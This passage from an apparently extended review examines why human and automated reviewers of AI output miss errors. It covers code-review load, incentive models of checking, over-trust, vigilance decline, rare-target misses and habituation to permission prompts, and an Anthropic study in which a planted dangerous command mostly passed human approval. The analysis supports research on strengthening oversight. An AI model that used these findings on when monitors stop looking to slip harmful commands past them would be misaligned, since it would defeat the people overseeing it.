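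The elasticity cannot show how much of this is due to review. Demirer and colleagues infer it from how gains shrink from stage to stage, so it would be low whichever human task was scarce. Jellyfish, commenting on the first version of Chen and Stratton's paper, listed requirements, design decisions, testing and deployment alongside review as possible limits. It also suggested that engineers use some of the time they save to test more thoroughly or work on old problems in the code, which would improve software without adding features.

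Demand may be scarce too, and faster approval would not help an app that nobody wants. New apps became more common on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, but Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces they examined.

### A company where reviewers wrote less

Not every firm responded to the extra code with longer, more detailed reviews. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached this target in the tenth month.

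By then the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had about doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 percent to 68 percent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

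The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include a written comment. The share of pull requests that received a review with a comment fell from about 39 percent to 21 percent, while the share approved without one stayed at about half. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave about twice as many approvals without comments as before. The total number of reviews with comments therefore grew with the number of reviewers, but more slowly than the amount of code.

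A silent approval does not prove rubber-stamping, since in some cases an automated reviewer may have already raised the only problem. Reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) and later fixes stayed flat, so He and colleagues found no visible drop in quality on those measures. These measures are coarse, though, and a flawed change can stay in the code for a long time without anyone reverting it.

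The company may differ from the average firm in Chen and Stratton's data partly because of its target. A manager who counts merged pull requests rewards approval and gives no credit for a careful objection. The company had also put automated reviewers on most of its code, which made it easier for people to leave the checking to the tools. Evidence from one company is not enough to separate these causes.

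Some of the decline might have happened without coding agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But 228 developers in repositories without agent activity showed the same pattern, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. The study by He and colleagues had a comparison group for AI's effect on developers' output, but none for the company-wide decline in review. Their figures show that scrutiny fell as the load grew, but not how much of the decline the load caused.

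### What practitioners say about the load

Developers disagree publicly and at length about these issues. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. They used a language model to label passages in a sample of 3,100, nearly all about review in some form, then identified by hand the causes and effects the writers described. The study describes developers' opinions, but it can't establish what share of developers hold each view and doesn't verify their accounts of what happened at work.

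A common complaint is that agents now write code faster than people can review it, so review holds up delivery. Some developers say this has moved them from coding, which they enjoy, to reviewing, which they don't, and they fear disengagement and burnout. Maintainers of open-source projects, who often review strangers' contributions, complain of large numbers of poor AI-generated changes that save contributors time but use up maintainers' time.

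Other writers think human review is no longer necessary and would leave it to AI reviewers or to the agent that wrote the code. Their opponents worry that developers will stop understanding their own software, because review used to be one of the ways they learned it. Agarwal and colleagues theorise from this dispute that whether review gets better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises the work, rather than on AI itself. They present this as a set of hypotheses to test, and acknowledge that their sources over-represent vocal early adopters and include vendors with a commercial interest.

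Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to make the agents' work more visible and by monitoring the pipelines in which agents run. Anthropic uses AI far more than most companies, so its employees probably have more AI output to read than workers elsewhere.

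### What a review log leaves out

The evidence on delay is fairly strong. In a large sample of firms, code waited longer both before and during review once AI agents were in use. Judging whether a given review was any good is much harder from the same records.

Longer review times do not guarantee closer reading. At the company that He and colleagues studied, average review time rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, but that developer's pull requests also grew by about 37 percent, so time per line probably fell. An increase in comments is also ambiguous. A reviewer who used to catch eight errors in ten and now catches 14 in 20 has more to comment on, but misses six errors instead of two.

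Whether anyone reviewed a change depends on who counts as a reviewer. In public GitHub data, Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 percent. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

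In the same data, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14 percent by early 2026. But a recorded review may be a single click, and the log does not show whether the reviewer read the code first.

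## When approving without checking is the reviewer's cheapest choice

Approving an output with a single click may be sensible for a reviewer, because checking takes time and most outputs may be fine. Lijo models this decision with search theory, which Bernard Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. The model gives the length of check that minimizes the total time spent, and sometimes that length is zero.

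### What a minute of checking is worth

Suppose an output is wrong with probability q, the error rate. If it contains an error, a reviewer who looks for V minutes finds it with probability

1 − exp(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time a reviewer takes to find an error when there is one. (The same letter stood for a rate in Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model.) If κ is five minutes, the reviewer finds 63 percent of errors within five minutes, 86 percent within ten and 95 percent within 15.

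A found error costs R minutes to repair. An escaped one costs c minutes later, for whoever has to deal with it, so finding an error saves c − R minutes. After V minutes, the probability that the output contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is q × exp(−V/κ). Looking longer pays only while the expected saving per minute is greater than the minute it costs:

q × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ > 1

The reviewer should therefore stop when the probability of an unfound error has fallen to

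q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is no higher than q† at the outset, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the cheapest choice is to approve the output unread. If q is higher, setting q × exp(−V/κ) equal to q† gives the best checking time:

V = κ × ln(q/q†)

In Lijo's main example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an escaped error counts as 600 minutes lost. The threshold q† is then 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. An output with a 10 percent chance of being wrong is worth checking for about 12 minutes.

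A queue raises the threshold, as it did in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. If every minute of checking also added two minutes of waiting for other people, q† would triple to about 2.5 percent and the 12-minute check would shrink to about seven minutes.

### Why better AI may not mean fewer escaped errors

The table applies Lijo's formulas to AI systems with different error rates, keeping the costs the same.

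| Error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 8.5 |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

As the AI's error rate falls from 30 percent to 1 percent, the number of escaped errors doesn't change, because the reviewer always stops at the same remaining risk and reaches it sooner with better AI. Escaped errors become rarer only once the error rate drops below the threshold, where the reviewer no longer checks anything. A manager who tracked only the catch rate would see it fall from 92 percent to 15 percent as the error rate fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, even though no more errors were getting through.

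Making outputs easier to check reduces escaped errors. If κ fell from five minutes to two and a half, the threshold and the number of escaped errors would both halve. At a 10 percent error rate, the check would also shorten from about 12 minutes to eight. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, likewise argues that whether an AI tool pays for itself under full review depends more on the cost of checking than on the frequency of errors.

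An experiment with professional recruiters supports part of this. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 of them to judge 44 job applications each, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some used an AI system that was right about 85 percent of the time, and others used one that was right about 75 percent of the time. The recruiters knew these figures and practised with feedback first. Those with the better system spent less time on each application and looked at less of the information, as Lijo's model predicts.

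But recruiters with the better system were also less accurate than those with the worse one, and Lijo's model doesn't predict that for people who know the true error rate. Dell'Acqua explains it with a different model, in which a recruiter either makes no effort or makes a full effort and always gets the right answer. The recruiter makes the effort only when the AI's recommendation leaves enough doubt. A more precise system leaves less doubt, so the recruiter does less independent work, and over some range this reduces accuracy more than the better AI improves it. The recruiters may also have trusted the better system more than its 85 percent accuracy justified.

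### When someone else pays for the error

Lijo's reviewer counts all 600 minutes lost to an escaped error, no matter who loses them, but real reviewers may not. Suppose the error takes 60 minutes of the reviewer's own time, and customers or another department lose the other 540. The reviewer's personal threshold for checking is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10 percent, so they approve an output with a 10 percent chance of being wrong without checking it.

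Approving the output unread is the right choice for the reviewer because it takes an average of six minutes of their time, while the 12-minute check would take almost 14, including repairs and the errors they would still miss. For the organisation as a whole, unread approval takes an average of 60 minutes, compared with 18 for the check. Across 1,000 such outputs, it also lets through 100 errors instead of 8.5.

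Telling this reviewer to be more careful would mean asking them to work against their own interests, not to stop being lazy. If they bore 15 minutes or less of the loss, they would never check anything, even an output they knew to be wrong, because finding and fixing the error would take them at least as much time as they would lose by leaving it in. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same decision in code review, where a shallow review is rational even for someone who intends to be careful when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

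Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which a worker decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to AI, and how hard to check the result. The employer gains more from success and loses more from failure than the worker does, so workers who are bad at spotting errors may pass on unchecked AI output when the employer would prefer them to do the work themselves. A slight improvement in the AI can make such a worker switch from doing everything by hand to delegating everything and checking nothing.

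One remedy is to pay reviewers for accuracy, but as AI improves and errors become rarer, an employer must pay more to keep people looking for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the "human-AI contracting paradox", according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. By Lijo's formula, a reviewer will begin to check only if they would personally lose more than R + κ/q minutes from an escaped error. That is 60 minutes at a 10 percent error rate, 510 at 1 percent and 5,010 at 0.1 percent.

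This hardly matters if an escaped error wastes only 600 minutes in total, since outputs with a 0.1 percent error rate aren't worth checking then anyway. It matters when errors are both very rare and very damaging, such as a command that deletes a live database. The organisation may then want every output checked, but no employee could bear a penalty large enough to make checking worth their while. Huang and colleagues consider paying workers for the checking itself, where an employer can observe it, and find that this makes more of them verify.

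### Believing that errors are rarer than they are

A reviewer who bears the full loss from errors may still check too little because they over-trust the AI, meaning that they underestimate its error rate. If they believe errors are m times rarer than they are, they check for κ × ln(m) fewer minutes and stop when the true remaining risk is m times q†, so they let through m times as many errors as they would with an accurate estimate.

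Take the output with a 10 percent chance of being wrong and a reviewer who believes the chance is 1 percent. They check for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes, and 85 errors escape in every 1,000 outputs instead of 8.5. Including repairs they skip, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per output, but the additional errors cost about 46 minutes later. The net loss is

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

or 33.5 minutes per output. A manager who looked only at review times would take this reviewer for the more efficient one.

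The m-fold increase applies only if the true error rate is high enough that both reviewers do some checking. At a true rate of 5 percent, a reviewer who believed it was 0.5 percent wouldn't check at all and would miss all 50 errors per 1,000 outputs, about six times as many as a well-informed reviewer would miss.

Overestimating the error rate is safer than underestimating it, because a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about seven minutes per output.

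Consultants in a later experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo re-examines, behaved as over-trusting reviewers would. Their task looked like ordinary consulting work, but GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5 percent got it right. With GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, they took 26.2 minutes and 60 percent got it right. Lijo acknowledges that they may have checked little because they had little at stake, and that the published data can't separate this from over-trust.

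People can also trust AI too little. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI tool outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, but their average performance did not change when they used it, partly because they gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement.

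### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo tested how a wrong belief about the error rate affects an AI reviewer, since an experimenter can set the true rate and tell the reviewer a different one. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings. Each brief was either correct or contained one wrong figure that Lijo had planted. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's statement at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as 600, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of briefs were wrong.

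When Lijo gave it the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic. At 2 percent, it looked up nothing in about three-quarters of its reviews. At 10 percent and above, it checked every line in every review. It almost never checked only some of the lines, so it didn't show the gradual increase in checking that the model predicts.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 12 of which contained a wrong figure, and told it that the error rate was 3 percent. The reviewer made no lookup in 29 of the 40 reviews and approved nine of the 12 wrong figures. When Lijo told it the true rate of 30 percent, it caught all 12 in the same drafts. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so it missed errors because it looked up less, not because it judged what it saw more leniently.

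Warning reviewers to treat the stated rate as unverified did little good. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified but checked nothing. Seven of the 12 wrong figures went undetected.

Lijo tested one AI model, which had the costs written into its instructions and acted on them, so the result is not evidence about people. Human reviewers are seldom told what an escaped error costs and might not do the calculation. The result is more directly relevant to organisations that use automated reviewers, because a single outdated figure in the instructions could stop most of the checking.

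### Errors that more time doesn't find

The constant number of escaped errors depends on the assumption that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error, but some errors never turn up. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know the rules for reporting greenhouse-gas emissions won't learn them by studying a company's table for longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that gave no visible sign. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of faults specific to the work.

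Such blind spots change the conclusion about better AI. Suppose a reviewer can't recognise 30 percent of errors however long they look. At a 10 percent error rate, 30 outputs in every 1,000 contain an error the reviewer can't recognise, and the total number of escaped errors rises from 8.5 to 38.5. Halving the error rate would now cut the total to 23.5, because it would halve the number of unrecognisable errors, which longer reviews can't reduce.

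Even when all errors are findable, the chance of finding one may rise or fall as the search goes on. Lijo tried both cases, and the escape rate was no longer constant. The result on over-trust still held. In all 12 comparisons, the over-trusting reviewer took no longer than the well-informed one and let at least as many errors through. Lijo also proves that this holds for any relation between checking time and the chance of finding an error, as long as more time never lowers that chance.

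The model also allows only one error per output and assumes that repairs work. A large pull request may contain several errors, and fixing one can introduce another. A reviewer who finds one error might reasonably look harder for a second. The model leaves out false rejections, which would take time without changing the number of escaped errors.

The estimated loss from an escaped error may be the weakest point in practice, because organisations seldom know how large that loss is. With the other numbers unchanged, an output with a 3 percent chance of being wrong is worth checking for 18 minutes if the loss is 6,000 minutes, and not worth checking if it is 100. The error rate is also uncertain, and showing that it is below 0.85 percent would take about 350 fully checked outputs with no errors.

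### Whether people check more when more is at stake

If reviewers weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, they should check more when they lose more from errors. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this with 114 people who solved difficult mazes with help from a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the same series of studies, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanation made mistakes easier to spot. Both results fit Lijo's model, in which the reward changes c and the explanation changes κ.

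Shaw and Nave found a larger effect in an experiment with 450 people who could consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether each answer was right. When people in this group consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the group without payment or feedback, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they weren't just rejecting more advice overall. The experiment can't separate the effect of the payment, which raised the stakes, from that of the feedback, which could correct a wrong belief about the AI's error rate.

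In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), money also made people more accurate and less willing to rely on AI advice. They were still less ready to admit that they didn't know than people who had no AI advice.

Higher stakes can make people check for longer without checking better. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease from images, first alone and then with an AI system that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and offered them a bonus of £1.50. Johnson told the other group that it was life-threatening, offered them £4.50 and set a stricter accuracy target. The second group took longer with the AI's advice but accepted more of its wrong diagnoses.

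In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stick with a correct judgement when the AI contradicted it. In the high-stakes group this link nearly disappeared. Johnson suggests that people under pressure who couldn't verify their own judgement may have deferred to the AI. The result is evidence against the assumption that more checking time catches more errors, but the experiment was small and changed the bonus, the target and the description of the disease all at once.

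In the much larger greenhouse-gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, performance bonuses had no consistent effect. The model is consistent with this if the bonus was too small to make extra checking worthwhile, or if more time wouldn't have revealed the errors people missed. But if the model can explain both an effect and no effect, neither result is a strong test of it. A stricter test would tell people the true error rate, increase the penalty for missed errors step by step, and record whether people start checking near the level the model predicts.

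## How scrutiny falls over a long run of approvals

Even reviewers with a strong incentive to catch errors can get worse at it during a long session. Psychologists have studied three processes that could explain this. In the vigilance decrement, people notice a smaller share of signals the longer they watch for them. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In habituation, people respond less strongly to something that keeps reappearing. An approval step that shows hundreds of similar prompts, almost all of them safe, could cause all three. The right remedy depends on which process is responsible, because a break may restore a tired reviewer's attention but doesn't change the rarity of errors, which causes the low-prevalence effect.

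### The clock test

During the Second World War, British radar operators searched for German submarines from aircraft over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated the job in a laboratory.

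Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes an experiment in which participants watched a pointer move round a blank white dial, one step per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes the pointer skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. A break after the first half hour restored it completely. In another version, a telephone message after an hour urged participants to try harder, and they immediately noticed more of the skips. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, since telling participants to be on high alert while a simulated aircraft crossed a danger zone made no difference.

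Many later experiments found the same decline. According to the National Academies, it is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. In several studies, however, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. Reading a pull request is also complex work, which may be one reason code reviewers in Chen and Stratton's data kept up their effort under load.

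Psychologists disagree about why performance falls during long periods of watching. The older view is that watching is so undemanding that people lose alertness. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, argue that it is demanding and drains mental resources. They cite ultrasound studies of the brain that link falling performance to changes in those resources, and participants' reports of distress and disengagement, which grow over time and are worse on harder tasks. Grier et al. (2003) also attribute missed signals to spent resources rather than low arousal, while Helton and Russell (2015) mention attempts to reconcile the two views. If Warm and colleagues are right, an approval step that demands more effort for each prompt could tire reviewers sooner.

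A skipped step on Mackworth's clock is over in a second, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it, but a permission prompt stays on the screen until the reviewer answers. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in view. Someone who approves a dangerous command had as long as they wanted to read it, so the clock test is weaker evidence about approval gates than its fame might suggest.

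### Why a falling catch rate is hard to explain

A catch rate can fall because reviewers become less able to tell good outputs from bad ones, become more willing to approve, or stop looking at some outputs. The table starts with a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors and rejects 10 percent of good outputs, then applies each change separately.

| Change in the reviewer | Catch rate | Good outputs rejected |
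|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% |
| Less able to tell good from bad | 53% | 10% |
| More willing to approve | 53% | 2% |
| Approves a third of outputs unread | 53% | 7% |

An organisation that seeded errors would see the same drop in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, it would also need to know how often the reviewer rejects good work.

Vigilance researchers have argued about these explanations since 1963. That year, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people on watch grow reluctant to report a doubtful signal, and a rival team found that they grow less able to detect one. Reluctance to report a signal corresponds to a reviewer's willingness to approve an output. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies, summarised in *The vigilance decrement*, found a loss of detection ability in the large majority of 138 experimental conditions.

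Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that much of this apparent loss could be an artefact. If people almost never raise a false alarm, their false-alarm rate has no room to fall. When they become more reluctant to report anything, only their correct detections drop, and the calculated d′ wrongly indicates a loss of ability.

Thomson and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. One group also saw words for other creatures, which are easier to confuse with the targets than words for household objects. When they compared responses to only the targets and these lures, the loss of ability disappeared but the reluctance remained. Critics replied that Thomson's team had ignored large parts of the literature. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used another method and found poorer discrimination, more reluctance and more lapses. But other researchers who applied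 that method to a larger data set found evidence of lapses instead of poorer discrimination.

The same difficulty arises with Claude Code. Its users reject only 3 percent of permission prompts, so their rate of false rejections must already be very low, and a drop would be hard to detect.

People may also become reluctant to report signals because they learn how rare they are. A 1978 analysis of 30 studies supported the idea that people begin by expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they adjust to the true rate.

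### When errors are rare

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare, which suggests that they were less willing to report one. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, considers this reluctance an important part of the effect, but not all of it.

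If an AI system made fewer errors, reviewers would miss fewer, but the number missed would fall by a smaller proportion than the number made. At the miss rates in that experiment, people searching 1,000 pictures would miss 35 tools if there were 500 to find and 3 if there were 10, so a 50-fold drop in tools would reduce misses only about 12-fold.

Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 pictures for tools, after a warning not to answer "absent" automatically. This time, half of them could press a key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer.

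| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could correct their answers, the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant, although a test with ten people per group could easily fail to detect a modest effect. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often noticed the tool but answered too fast. A programmer can make the same mistake at a permission prompt, and correcting it a second later may be too late if the command has already run.

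Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect extended to radiology, where readers take 30 to 90 seconds over a scan, and cited an earlier laboratory study that found no sign of it. But in a later study, Wolfe and his colleagues added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, with the radiologists' consent, over many months so that cancers remained rare. Radiologists missed about 30 percent of the added cancers, more than twice the share they missed when they read the 100 cases as a set. Wolfe reports similar results for laboratory staff who screen for cervical cancer and for newly trained airport screeners.

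People also miss rare kinds of target more often than common ones. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A reviewer who often rejects clumsy commands may therefore still miss a rare one that publishes a password.

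Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of a picture they haven't looked at. In its experiments, people found more rare letters when the researchers mixed in extra searches that always contained a target. The benefit was largely confined to targets like the added ones, and the researchers attribute it to people coming to think those targets were more common. If that is right, giving reviewers more time won't help much while the reviewers still expect to find nothing.

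### Prompts that people stop reading

Habituation depends on how similar the prompts are, not on how many are dangerous. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning and kept falling with each repetition.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over the week. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing apps on their own phones or tablets grew less likely to heed warnings about the permissions the apps requested.

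Some participants saw warnings that kept changing in appearance, for example with a new colour or a zooming animation, and their response declined much less than that of participants whose warnings stayed the same. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that these changes led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time. This is good evidence that repetition itself causes some of the decline, since general tiredness should have affected both groups equally.

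Vance and colleagues also summarise a 2013 experiment that closely resembles the situation in which a dangerous command appears in a routine prompt. Online workers saw the same message box repeatedly in quick succession. When its text then changed, only 14 percent noticed immediately. In a follow-up study, the share who noticed fell to a third when the box appeared more often.

People can also carry the habit from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how people used to ordinary notifications come to tune out security warnings too, possibly even when they can consciously tell the two apart. A programmer who dismisses pop-ups all day might therefore already have the habit when the first approval request appears.

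Evidence from medicine is more mixed. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of computer alerts about drugs. The study itself covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The median clinician accepted 19 percent of them. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient.

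Other results from the study count against habituation as the main cause. Clinicians did not become less responsive to six new reminders in the months after they were introduced, and those with more patient visits were no less likely to accept reminders. However, Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50 percent to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Clinicians may also ignore a repeated reminder because they have already dealt with it. In that case they have judged the reminder to be of little value, and changing its colour would not help.

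### Trusting a machine that has been reliable

The processes described so far can affect someone who only reviews. Complacency, as Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described it in 2010, arises when people also have other work to do. If a machine has been reliable, they move their attention to tasks that seem to need it more, and then check the machine too rarely to notice when it fails. This can be a sensible use of limited attention, and it resembles the incentive explanation for low checking. But the machine's good record on routine work may be a poor guide to the rare case in which it goes wrong.

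Mitchell and colleagues point out that programmers who use coding agents have to pursue their own goals and oversee the agent at the same time. As they intervene less, they become less aware of what the agent is doing. By the time a dangerous command appears, they may have lost the context they need to judge it. For example, a command to delete a folder looks harmless to someone who has forgotten that the folder holds the only copy of their data.

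### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In Anthropic's seeded-error study, published in August 2026, a dangerous command replaced a routine prompt at a real approval gate. Of the 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command had no effect.

If sampling error were the only source of error, the true refusal rate would be between about 12 and 16 percent. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

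The steep drop from 17 to 5 percent explains few of the misses. If all the testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 179 would have blocked it, 36 more than did, and the other 874 would still have approved it. Most of the misses would therefore have happened even without a long run of approvals to tire the testers.

Inattention to anything outside the main task may explain much of this. The testers were busy writing code and had not been told to look for dangerous commands. Wolfe describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small lung nodules, and only four reported a picture of a gorilla that researchers had placed in one scan. People who search for rare tools miss far fewer of them than the testers missed dangerous commands, probably partly because they know what they are looking for.

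### How far to trust the result

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the automated alternative, which is a reason to want an independent replication and a full account of the method, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. Anthropic's article doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The participants are "professional testers" in the article but "paid developers" in a chart published with it, which matters if some of them rarely use a command line.

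The testers also had little at stake, and one who realised that the command couldn't destroy anybody's work could reasonably approve it. Programmers working on their own code would probably block more. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the bias could run in either direction. Higher stakes are unlikely to eliminate the problem. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, suitably distributed rewards helped people find rare targets, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

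The decline within sessions is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester was given only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing testers who were given it early with others who were given it late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned testers to these groups at random or how many were in each. If 100 testers were given the command after 50 prompts, a result of 5 percent would be compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 11 percent.

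Without random assignment, a difference between people can look like a decline in scrutiny. Suppose half the testers are careful and always have a 29 percent chance of blocking the command, while the other half are hasty and always have a 5 percent chance. If both types see the command early, the early blocking rate is 17 percent. If only hasty testers click fast enough to reach 50 prompts, the late rate is 5 percent. This reproduces Anthropic's figures even though nobody's scrutiny has fallen. Random assignment would rule this out, as long as testers who left early were still counted.

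Even a real decline in scrutiny could have several explanations. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has worked for longer, has seen more boxes that look the same, and has learned that dangerous commands are rare or absent. They may also have come to trust the agent and turned their attention to the coding task. The table lists a change to the experiment that would help isolate each explanation.

| Explanation | Change that should make late testers block more |
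|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | A half-hour break before the dangerous command |
| Low-prevalence effect | Several dangerous commands earlier in the session |
| Habituation | Prompts that vary in appearance |
| Complacency | No other work during the session |

Anthropic reports no comparison of this kind. The break would also be hard to interpret on its own, because habituation partly fades with rest. Knowing how often testers blocked harmless commands early and late in a session could help distinguish growing leniency from a loss of judgement. But if they never blocked a harmless command, Thomson's objection about false alarms would apply here too.

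The 83 percent failure rate near the start of the session is better evidence of the cause than the later decline, because fatigue from the session can't explain it. Habituation could, since it begins with the second exposure and people may bring it with them from other software. A low expectation of danger could too, if testers assume from the start that the study is harmless. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but it suggests that with shorter sessions alone, testers would still miss most dangerous commands.

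### Plans, prompts and sessions without prompts

Claude Code's usage data avoid some of the experiment's weaknesses because they come from people doing their own work. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that, as a group, they are willing to say no to the agent.

Plans may be rejected more often because more of them are unsuitable, so this contrast doesn't establish that reviewers read them more carefully. For example, a reviewer might reject 80 percent of unsuitable proposals and 1 percent of suitable ones, whether they are plans or commands. If 48 percent of plans and 2.5 percent of commands were unsuitable, this reviewer would reject about 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of commands with the same care.

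A plan also covers a whole task, while prompts interrupt the work many times, so users have less opportunity to become habituated to approving plans. Users who ask for plans may already be more careful. After approving a plan, they may regard the commands that follow as already settled. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Such a developer could scrutinise the plan and then miss a command that departs from it.

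Researchers could test whether plans get more scrutiny than permission prompts by putting the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a prompt for others, then comparing how often each group catches it. The 39 percent figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous steps, since a user can reject a plan for its choice of programming library and still overlook a step that deletes a database.

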